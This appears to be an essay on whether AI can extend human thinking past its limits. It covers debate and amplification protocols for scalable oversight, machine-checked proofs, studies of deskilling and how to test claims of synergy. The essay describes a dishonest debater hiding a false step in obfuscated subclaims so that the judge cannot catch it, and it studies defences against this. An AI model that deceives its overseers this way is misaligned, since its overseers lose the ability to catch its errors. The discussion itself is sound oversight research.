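Alice could have put the false prime elsewhere, but whenever her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves must be wrong too. If she had said six, Bob would have had nothing to challenge. The judge never needs to know how many primes there are. For the numbers up to about a billion, he would do 30 additions and test one number.

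In general, Alice wins if she has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge decides for her. If *H* stands for the judge's decision and *q* for the question, the condition is

∃*x*₁ ∀*x*₂ ∃*x*₃ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) = 1,

where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". With one statement by Alice and no reply, this gives the class NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, it gives PSPACE. A polynomial-time judge can therefore settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. The judge doesn't even have to read the whole debate. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), he needs to look at a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length merely doubles his reading.

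Debate also helps with claims that something doesn't exist. If Alice tells the charity that no combination of projects is better than hers, Bob can refute her by naming a better one, so the judge doesn't have to search for it. But the debaters still have to search. Optimal play requires Bob to find a better combination if there is one, and even a very fast machine can't search them all.

### Later versions and what they assume

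Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. They also worry that judges may believe what they want to hear, or fail to understand the point that decides a debate. Chen and colleagues add that the two debaters may differ in ability, and that both may be dishonest.

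In the *doubly-efficient debate* that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, the honest debater no longer needs unlimited computing power. Polynomial time is enough, even against a liar who has no such limit. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is. One debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument. The other, Bob, points to a step that he says is wrong, and a person judges that step. For a contract, a person might have to judge only a few sentences.

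The protocol assumes that Alice can write out an argument that people could check in full given enough time, which may not be true of a hunch she can't put into words. It is also mainly a way of training AI systems. Once the debaters are trained, people judge nothing themselves and trust Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw. The manager with the 300-page contract would save her ten hours of reading, but she would be relying on Bob to point out any flaw in Alice's answer.

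Bob may also fail to find a flaw that he is sure is there. A dishonest Alice can break an easy question into subclaims so difficult that neither of them can tell which one is false. Researchers saw this *obfuscated arguments problem* in experiments before anyone had a theory of it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by having Bob estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then has to pick a subclaim whose probability he got wrong and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. Bob wins if neither of them can locate a flaw.

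This protects the judge from obfuscation but makes it harder to win with some true arguments. Alice's argument has to be *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not greatly affect the conclusion. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps and fails if any one is false. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99% instead of 100%, the probability of the whole argument drops to 37%. The probability of an argument supported by several separate tests would hardly change. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true conclusion, the protocol rejects the conclusion. This is safe, but the judge misses some correct answers that the AI has found.

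An early version of the 2025 paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and corrected the error and are now co-authors. A computer has also formally checked one of the main theorems on doubly-efficient debate, in the way described below.

### Splitting a year's work into short tasks

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of debate, also proposed a way for a person with very little time to answer very large questions. She splits a question into parts, gives each part to an AI assistant and combines the answers. The assistants can split their parts in the same way. His post *Humans consulting HCH* describes the ideal case, in which a person can consult a machine that perfectly imitates her, the imitation can consult the same kind of machine, and so on without end. Christiano calls this a "pretty problematic model" of a person's considered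 judgement, but the best that anyone had specified precisely.

*A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review of these ideas by the research nonprofit Ought, describes workers who have 15 minutes per task. If each can pass on ten subquestions, and there are five levels of workers below the person at the top, the tree has 111,111 workers, who together work about 27,800 hours, or 14 years full-time. The person at the top works for 15 minutes. If the other workers are AI imitations of her, and if thinking can be divided up this way, she gets the result of years of her own thinking.

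Christiano and colleagues turned the idea into a training method called *iterated amplification*. A person answers questions with help from several copies of an AI, and the AI learns to give the answers that the person and the copies reached together. The person then works with copies of the improved AI, and the cycle repeats. The researchers tested the method on five simple tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The AI learned from tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples of correct answers. But a hand-written program split the questions, and the researchers say their experiments don't show whether people could split up interesting real tasks.

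Reliability is even harder to achieve, because errors build up over many steps and nobody here sees all of the work. The workers would have to check one another, or the person at the top would have to ask questions whose answers don't depend on every detail.

*Solving math problems by relay* describes a 2018 experiment in which each person spent ten minutes on a programming problem and then passed it to someone who had never seen it. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. A participant recalled opening a ten-page document and needing the whole ten minutes to read it. Progress was easier when someone had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. One of the organisers thought the experiment showed little about whether this way of working can succeed in general, since the problems, the teams or the software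 might have caused the difficulties.

Splitting problems into steps did help GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI. The research group EleutherAI gave it sums with brackets inside brackets, and it did better working in steps at every level of nesting. At the simplest level, it got 66% right in steps and 15% when it answered directly. Two levels deeper, it got 17% right in steps and 2% directly. It still failed most of the harder sums because one wrong step spoils the answer.

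### Judges who see only part of the evidence

Ought (2020) tested whether people could check an argument if each of them saw only one step. Experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and wrote claims about them, and about half of the claims were false. They supported each claim with subclaims and quotations, and other experts added quotations in rebuttal. Judges who hadn't read the review then rated single steps, and a claim passed only if every step seemed valid.

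| What the judges rated | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, step by step | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought chose the settings for combining the ratings after seeing the results, to keep false claims out. With other settings, the accuracy of the full method fell as low as 55%. Judges often failed to notice that evidence was missing. In one case, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad for political reasons that a film banned in China had spread abroad. The subclaims showed that he was glad, but not that his reasons were political. The rebuttal could contain only quotations, so it could not show that this evidence was missing.

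The table also suggests that a checker who is good enough for a careful AI may be useless for one that is usually wrong. With subclaims, 10 of the 11 claims that judges accepted were true. But if only one claim in ten had been true to begin with, judges who accepted true and false claims at the same rates would accept about 42 true claims and 36 false ones out of 1,000. Nearly half of the accepted claims would then be false.

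Experiments with full debates have gone better, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues see "some positive signs" in three of them. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about long stories before a judge who could see only the quotations the debaters showed. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in a similar test, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weaker models as judges, found that the judges did better with debate than when they answered directly if the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but that results were mixed otherwise.

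In the successful tests, the debaters mostly knew more than the judge but didn't necessarily reason better. Irving and colleagues had suggested using extra knowledge as a substitute for better reasoning in 2018, because the AI systems of the time were weaker than people at most tasks. Their test used images of handwritten digits. A program identified 59.4% of the digits when it saw six random pixels, and 88.9% when an honest debater and a liar each chose three pixels and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without that commitment, the program identified 74.4%.

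A judge can be sure that a quotation or a pixel is real, even if it is misleading. A judge of a new physical theory may have no evidence that is as certain. Even with 88% accuracy, judges get about one verdict in eight wrong, and in some of those cases they presumably rejected the honest debater, much as the radiologists overruled a correct AI.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight* (2022) tried a simpler arrangement: people answered difficult questions by chatting with an unreliable language model. They did better than both the model alone and people without it. The researchers could measure the gain because they already had the right answers. If the questions had been too hard for anyone to answer, the participants might have felt just as confident, but nobody could have told whether they were right.

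### Computations that nobody can survey

People relied on computations they couldn't follow long before language models existed. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person if she doesn't know all the things about it that bear on whether to trust the result (*The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, 2009). It is *essentially* opaque if a being like her could never know all of those things. A large climate simulation might take 10¹⁸ steps. A person going through them at one step a second would need about 32 billion years.

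She can still test such a process by reading parts of the program, running it on the climate of the last century and comparing its results with those of a program that other people wrote. She can't follow every step because the process is opaque, but people seldom check anything that thoroughly.

Mathematicians faced this problem in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Their proof relied on a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that no mathematician could survey this proof, so anyone who accepted it was partly relying on something like an experiment. One reply is that mathematicians already rely on colleagues' work they haven't checked, but some person has usually understood each part of that work. No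 person had gone through all the cases in this proof.

Philosophers disagree about whether such reliance gives people knowledge. According to *reliabilism*, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, people can learn a truth from a reliable AI without understanding how the AI found it, just as they can learn the time from a good clock.

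Laurence BonJour, another American philosopher, objected with the story of Norman, a reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he is one. Norman comes to believe that the president is in New York, and he is right. Many people feel that he doesn't know this, because from his own point of view the belief is no better than a guess. A user who believes a chatbot with no idea how often it has been right is in much the same position, even if the chatbot is reliable.

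Looking at the AI's record answers BonJour well enough for problems like the ones in the record. But people can compile a record only on problems whose answers they can check, and premise 5 is about problems whose answers they can't. An AI that is right 99% of the time on textbook problems may be right 60% of the time on open ones. Philosophers call a related difficulty the *generality problem*. The same answer can be described as coming from "an AI", from "this AI doing algebra" or from "this AI on a problem unlike any it has seen", and each of these processes may have a different success rate.

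A person can know that a result is true without understanding it. Suppose an AI gives an engineer a correct formula for the load a steel bridge can bear. She can use it to build the bridge, but if the client switches to aluminium, she can't tell whether the formula still applies. An engineer who understood why it worked could. She can ask the AI again, but then she has to rely on its new answer too.

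### Proofs checked by machine

Mathematics is the best case for premise 5, because a computer can check a proof. Lean is a programming language and *proof assistant*. A mathematician or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps. In 2005, Georges Gonthier published a proof of the four-colour theorem that a similar system, Coq, had checked in full. Nobody has surveyed its steps either, but a sceptic now has to doubt a small, much-tested program instead of the work of many people and a special-purpose computation.

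To check a 10,000-line proof, a person reads only the theorem and the definitions it uses, which may take up a page, and the kernel checks the rest. She doesn't need to trust the AI, just as she didn't need to trust it about the factors of 8,633.

She still has to check that the formal theorem means what she thinks it means. Fermat's last theorem states that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. If someone forgot the word "positive" when translating it into Lean, an AI could refute the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³, and the kernel would correctly accept the refutation. Conditions that contradict one another cause a subtler problem. Lean will accept a proof that every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3 is even, because there are no such numbers, and it will also accept a proof that they are all odd. In a theorem with twenty technical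 conditions, a contradiction like this can be hard to spot.

A formal check also can't show whether a result is new. In October 2025, a manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a collection by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had instead found existing solutions in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Finding the solutions was still useful, and they may all have been correct.

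### Tao on proofs that nobody understands

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026), a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, asks what mathematicians want from proofs once AI can supply plenty of them. He starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, but finds it inadequate because it would reward the false proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that amateurs already send to mathematicians. So he adds that someone must verify the solutions. An AI might still produce a long, verified proof that nobody understands, including the people who prompted it, so he also adds that mathematicians must be able to explain the result, absorb it into their own work and eventually include it in the field's standard theory.

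The database of Erdős problems already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. For a substantial number of them, no expert has volunteered to verify the proof and vouch for it, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to do so.

AI has done well on research problems whose answers experts checked. Tao reports on First Proof, a project that gives AI systems research problems whose solutions nobody has posted online. In the second batch, in 2026, experts refereed four systems' answers to ten problems. At least one system earned a passing grade on seven of them, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. No system passed on the other three, and a user without referees would have had to work out for herself which answers to believe.

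Tao proposes that mathematicians shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He would consider a proof incomplete if no human could properly explain it, even if a computer had verified it. He also warns that AI can make a proof too smooth. In a human-written proof, an awkward remark or an unusually careful lemma shows readers where the difficulty lies. Polishing it away makes the proof easier to read but harder to learn from.

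His standard concerns what mathematics is for, and a verified theorem that fails it is still true. A programmer who needs to know that a sorting method never loses an entry can rely on a verified proof that nobody can explain. The same proof is of little use to a mathematician who hopes to apply the idea behind it to another problem. Premise 5 is therefore close to true for the programmer, but the mathematician still has to understand the proof, which is slow work.

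### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. They cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science. The company consulted an independent group of mathematicians on how to release the results, but the group hasn't endorsed them.

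OpenAI published Lean versions of many but not all of the proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company acknowledged that results without a Lean version could contain errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that about half of the results were released without full verification.

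Errors emerged within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 more, correcting proofs, statements, conditions and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Formal checks catch sign errors, so the faulty argument had presumably not passed one. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, which is to its credit, but the audit wasn't independent. The small number of withdrawals so far is little evidence of whether manuscripts that nobody has examined closely are correct.

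To rely on one of these manuscripts, a reader needs answers to several questions, and Lean can settle only one of them.

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow? | Lean, if there is a formal proof |
| Is the formal theorem the one the manuscript announces? | A mathematician who reads the theorem and its definitions |
| Is the result new? | Someone who knows the literature, perhaps with an AI's help |
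| Why is it true? | A mathematician who has understood the proof |

Understanding a result may take longest. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes how a senior colleague of the writer tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. The article also reports that ChatGPT called one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". A chatbot's opinion is weak evidence about a proof. If that result has a formal version, reading the theorem and running the check would be a much better test.

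The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. If an expert needed 20 hours to assess each manuscript, assessing all 722 would take more than seven years of full-time work. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, the expert can skip checking each step and may need only an hour or two to compare the formal theorem with the original problem. Otherwise, someone has to formalise the proof or read it.

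## What happens to the person's own ability?

An expert can compare a formal theorem with the original problem because she learned the mathematics before an AI could do it for her. None of the five premises concerns how she keeps that skill. Writers who hold the strong view assume, usually without stating it, that the person's own ability is the same after a year of working with the AI as it was on the first day.

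The user in the earlier example caught four of the five errors in an assistant's 100 answers. After a year in which the assistant has done all such work, she may catch only two. Three errors would then get through instead of one, even though the assistant is as good as before and she spends just as long checking. Synergy also becomes harder to achieve, because it depends on her overruling the AI mostly when it is wrong.

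### Practising with the answers at hand

Most of the experiments concern people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some practised without AI, some with ChatGPT, and some with a version of ChatGPT that gave hints but not the answer. They then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results.

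| Practised with | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Later test, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48% more | 17% worse |
| The version that gave only hints | 127% more | About the same |

Bastani and colleagues think that students used plain ChatGPT as a "crutch". The hints largely prevented the harm, but students who had them learned no more than students who worked alone, despite solving more than twice as many practice problems. Success with an AI's help is therefore a poor guide to what someone has learned. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the students who used AI were too optimistic about their own learning.

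*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found a similar pattern in randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI helped at first, but people who had used it then did worse without it and gave up more often than those who hadn't. A review, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), estimates the later loss at about 0.42 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had used AI would score below about two thirds of those who hadn't. Some of this loss may come from less patience rather than less skill, since people who give up sooner score lower even if they know as much as before.

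Experienced programmers can also miss out on learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks that used Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. On a quiz taken afterwards without AI, that half averaged 50% and the other half averaged 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

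The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a person most needs for checking an AI's code. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, and the median programmer with AI ran into only one. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned by working through those errors. They also watched recordings of the programmers with AI and grouped these programmers by how they used it.

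| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

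These groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. The programmers also chose their own way of working, so the more curious ones may have asked more questions. The other high scorers did about as well as the group without AI, which suggests that careful use preserved learning more than it improved it. The study took about an hour, and nobody needed Trio for their job. It also measured how well people learned a new skill, not whether they lost one they already had.

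### Endoscopists with the AI switched off

Researchers have to study experts to find evidence of lost ability. A colonoscopy is an examination of the large bowel with a camera, and a common measure of a doctor's skill is how often she finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

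| Examinations | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Before the clinics had AI | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI off | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, AI on | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. One explanation Budzyń and colleagues offer is that the doctors may have become less attentive after getting used to an AI that points out possible growths. It makes little difference to a patient whether the doctor missed a growth through lost skill or inattention.

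The last row of the table is a reason for caution, because even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it, though that difference could be chance. Either the AI made up for only half of what they had lost, or something else, possibly workload, lowered detection in both groups. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

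An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against blaming AI alone. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about another study of AI in colonoscopy, by Okumura and colleagues, interprets that study's results the opposite way. The Polish result is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't establish that AI makes doctors worse.

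### Longer records

Three months is still short for a skill that takes years to build. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data didn't show who used AI, so Yao looked for traces it might leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries. After ChatGPT's release, users whose traces were one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points, a difference equal to about 6% of the average gain.

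But among users who had also reached elite contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person, stronger traces had no clear link with slower progress on Codeforces. Among those of them who had started in the AI era and reached the main university contest, a bigger shift towards the traces went with higher team scores (*p* = 0.055). Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, keep out people who let AI do their practice and admit people who use it to practise better.

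That may be right, but a programmer who is simply improving would also solve more problems at the first attempt. Codeforces doesn't enforce any ban on AI, so its ratings are an imperfect measure of unaided ability.

Yao also describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers by Autor and colleagues (2026), which had a control group. AI improved the lawyers' drafts while they had access to it. In a later task without AI, the senior lawyers who had used it did better than the control group. The junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but their scores were more often either poor or good. Autor and colleagues infer that AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

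### Go players after AlphaGo

The clearest evidence that a stronger machine can improve people's own ability comes from the board game Go. Shin and colleagues (2023) used a superhuman Go program to grade moves that professional players made over about seven decades. The program estimated a player's chance of winning after the move she made and after the move it rated best. A smaller gap between the two estimates meant a better decision.

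Scientific American reports that the quality of Go players' decisions stayed fairly level for 66 years. It began to climb after AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and other leading players in 2017. Players also began introducing new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves had on average contributed less to good decisions than familiar ones. Shin and colleagues found that new moves were associated with better decisions afterwards.

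Professionals play without AI, so this is a gain in unaided ability. There was no control group, but a change after 66 years of level performance is hard to attribute to coincidence. However, players learned from the same kind of program that was used to score their moves, so a player who memorised the openings those programs rate highly would score well. That would still be a gain in unaided ability, but a narrower one than better judgement in unfamiliar positions.

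Studies outside Go have also found gains in what people can do without AI. Yao cites a study by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. In a call centre, workers who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than they did before they got it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a 211-person experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without it by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of that gain was still there a week later.

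### Trying first

A professional Go player chooses her own move and can then check how the program rates it, so she makes the effort before seeing the answer and still gets feedback. She also knows that she will play the next game alone. An endoscopist using AI may see a growth marked on the screen before she has had a chance to notice it, so she may not make that effort. When the AI is off, nobody tells her what she missed, so she may get no feedback either.

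The other studies mostly fit this account. In Liu's trials, the harm was mainly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Contractor and Reyes found the largest gains among people who asked for explanations, while those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. But people in these studies chose how to use the AI, and a student who asks for the solution may do so because she is already struggling. Bastani and colleagues assigned the hints at random and found that they prevented harm to learning but did not improve it.

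Incentives may matter as much as method. Go and chess players can't consult a program during a contest, so they have a strong reason to learn from it beforehand. An office worker who can always use an AI assistant has much less reason to learn from it.

This practice takes time, which makes the limit of time harder to escape. A person who attempts every task before turning to the AI saves little time. She could instead do a tenth of her work by hand to keep her skills, but by Amdahl's law she could then work at most ten times faster. Nobody has yet measured how much practice is enough.

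### Measuring the change

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measures that would catch a decline. Let *Q*(person), *Q*(AI) and *Q*(pair) be scores on the same kind of task. The first measure is the pair's gain over the better of the two alone:

gain = (*Q*(pair) − best) / best, where best is the larger of *Q*(person) and *Q*(AI).

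The other is the rate at which the person's unaided score changes between two tests, at times *t*₁ and *t*₂, with the AI switched off:

drift = (*Q*(person at *t*₂) − *Q*(person at *t*₁)) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁).

Here is an example with invented numbers. An insurance company tests its claims assessors when it introduces an AI and again a year later.

| Correct decisions | At the start | After 12 months |
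|---|---|---|
| Assessors alone, AI off | 70% | 61% |
| AI alone | 80% | 90% |
| Together | 88% | 92% |
| Gain over the better of the two | 10% | 2.2% |

The drift is (61 − 70) / 12, or −0.75 percentage points a month. The AI improved, but the assessors got worse, and most of what they had added disappeared. A company that measured only the pairs would see its results improve from 88% to 92% and might conclude that its assessors were doing well.

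The gain shrinks as the AI gets better, whatever the person does. A pair that raises an AI's accuracy from 95% to 99% removes four fifths of its errors, but its gain is only 4.2%. Drift is hard to measure for one person. If an assessor decides 100 cases in each test, a fall of nine points could easily be luck, so the company would have to pool results from many assessors. It would also have to make sure that they worked without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did.

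Di Santi and Florida tested their measures on 1,000 simulated workers. They set the workers to learn about 48 times as fast when working alone as when using the AI, so the results can't show that AI erodes anyone's skill. No simulated arrangement beat the AI alone until Di Santi and Florida added a term that let human skill contribute to the joint result.

The simulation does show a problem with the drift measure. Workers who always used the AI ended up with almost no skill, yet their drift in the final period was about zero, presumably because they had little skill left to lose. A company that began testing its staff only after years of AI use could get the same reassuring result, so it also needs a score from when the staff started using AI.

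### The calculator reply

Di Santi and Florida suggest improving the joint performance of a person and an AI only as long as the person's own ability doesn't decline. By that rule, a clerk shouldn't have used a pocket calculator if it led her to stop doing sums in her head. A defender of combined systems can fairly reply that nobody misses that skill, and that what people can do without AI won't matter if they always have it.

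This reply is strong when the only risk is losing access. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 50 with AI, and that someone who has relied on AI for years would need 200 minutes by hand. If the AI is unavailable for one task in a hundred, she averages 51.5 minutes per task. Had she kept her skill, she would average 50.5, so practice would save time overall only if it took less than a minute per task. The calculation changes if the AI tends to fail at the worst moment, as when a pilot has to take over from an autopilot in a storm.

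But an AI can be wrong even when it is available. A calculator almost never gets a sum wrong, and its user keeps the important skills of knowing what to calculate and noticing an absurd result. Yao argues that the reply fails where the tool performs worst, as well as where it is unavailable, and cites an experiment in which consultants who used GPT-4 on a task beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to reach a correct solution. Later models can do more, but as long as they make mistakes that matter, someone has to be able to recognise those mistakes.

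Today's senior staff learned their trade without AI, so a firm can rely on their judgement for years while its juniors learn much less than the seniors did. The lost skill would become apparent only when the seniors retire. The patent lawyers are an early hint of this, since the seniors came out ahead without AI while the juniors' results were mixed.

The reply holds again once an AI is so reliable at a step that a person's checking adds nothing. She can then safely forget how to do the step, as most people have forgotten how to work out square roots by hand, but from then on the AI does it alone.

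## How should a claim to exceed human limits be tested?

Someone who stops checking an AI's work assumes that her checks add nothing, and only a test can show whether she is right. A claim to have escaped a human limit needs a stricter test. For example, two people with AI might claim to have done in three weeks what an institute does in a year. Suppose the institute employs 20 people and publishes 12 reviews a year, each weighing the evidence on one medical treatment, and the two people say they have written 12 reviews of the same kind.

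### Name the limit and the system

The claim could be about calendar time or labour. Taking three weeks instead of 52 is about 17 times as fast. The institute's staff work about 960 person-weeks a year (20 people for 48 weeks) and the pair worked six, so measured by labour, the pair was 160 times as productive. Unless the pair say beforehand which limit they mean, they can quote whichever number is more impressive.

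Neither number shows why the institute is slow. If its reviews spend four months of the year with outside referees and the pair used no referees, part of the time saved comes from skipping a check, which a team without AI could also have skipped. The limit on thinking being tested here is the hours people need to read and weigh studies, so either both sides must use referees or neither should.

The test also has to define what the system includes. Here it includes the two people, every copy of the model they ran, and anyone who wrote instructions for it or corrected its output. If the AI had access to the institute's earlier reviews of the same treatments, the pair also benefited from years of the institute's work, and three weeks understates the time involved.

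### Fix the outcome beforehand

Before the test starts, the testers should write down what counts as a finished review, which result matters most and how they will analyse it. This stops them from choosing the most flattering result afterwards. If AI made no difference and they compared 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. They could choose two outcomes, the time until a review is fit to publish and the share of its conclusions that are correct.

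A trial with beginners in a biology laboratory is a good model for such a test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to complete a series of practical tasks. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They had publicly registered the main outcome, completing all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) managed this, so the trial found no benefit from AI on its main outcome.

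Hong and colleagues measured many other things, and if they hadn't committed themselves in advance, they could have led with whichever result looked most exciting. They lowered one threshold for success after the trial had ended, but they did so before they knew who had used AI, and they reported the change.

### Choose the comparisons

Each of the claims about combined systems needs a different comparison.

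| The combined system does better than | What this supports |
|---|---|
| The same kind of people without AI | Augmentation |
| Those people and the AI alone | Synergy |
| People with ordinary tools and the same time and money | AI is a better use of the resources |

For the reviews, the testers could recruit people who know how to weigh medical evidence and randomly assign them to pairs with or without AI. Both kinds of pair would have three weeks, search engines, medical databases and statistical software. If the AI costs $30,000, the pairs without it should have $30,000 to spend on assistants. An AI working alone should get the same twelve topics, databases and computing budget, with one set of instructions and no further help.

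The institute is a poor comparison. Its staff also train newcomers and answer officials' questions, so twelve reviews would take them less than a year if they did nothing else. The two people may also be unusually quick, and comparing them with the institute doesn't account for that as random assignment would.

In the laboratory trial, the internet-only group had the same sessions, equipment and internet access as the group with AI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The researchers blocked AI tools on the internet-only group's devices and network. Four of that group's 76 members still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. The trial had no AI-only group, because a chatbot can't do physical lab work, so it could test for augmentation but not for synergy.

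Researchers call the score of people without AI a *human baseline*. In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 such baselines, argued that they need more rigour and fuller reporting, and published a checklist. It matters, for example, whether people and models answered the same questions, and whether the people were experts or whoever was available online. A test of the institute claim could easily go wrong by using a weak baseline. A pair with AI would beat two students who had never read a clinical trial, but that wouldn't show how the pair compares with the institute.

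The AI's score alone is no substitute for measuring how the person and the AI perform together. *ChatBench* (2025) points to a large gap between standard benchmarks, which test a model by itself, and the way people use one.

### Look at where the pair improves

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) objects that comparing people with and without AI can't show where a gain comes from. The AI may have supplied the answers, or the person and the AI may have reached answers together that neither would have found alone. One way to tell these apart is to look at questions the AI got wrong by itself. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025), 667 people answered reasoning questions with and without AI. They did better with the AI even on questions it couldn't answer alone, so they weren't merely copying it.

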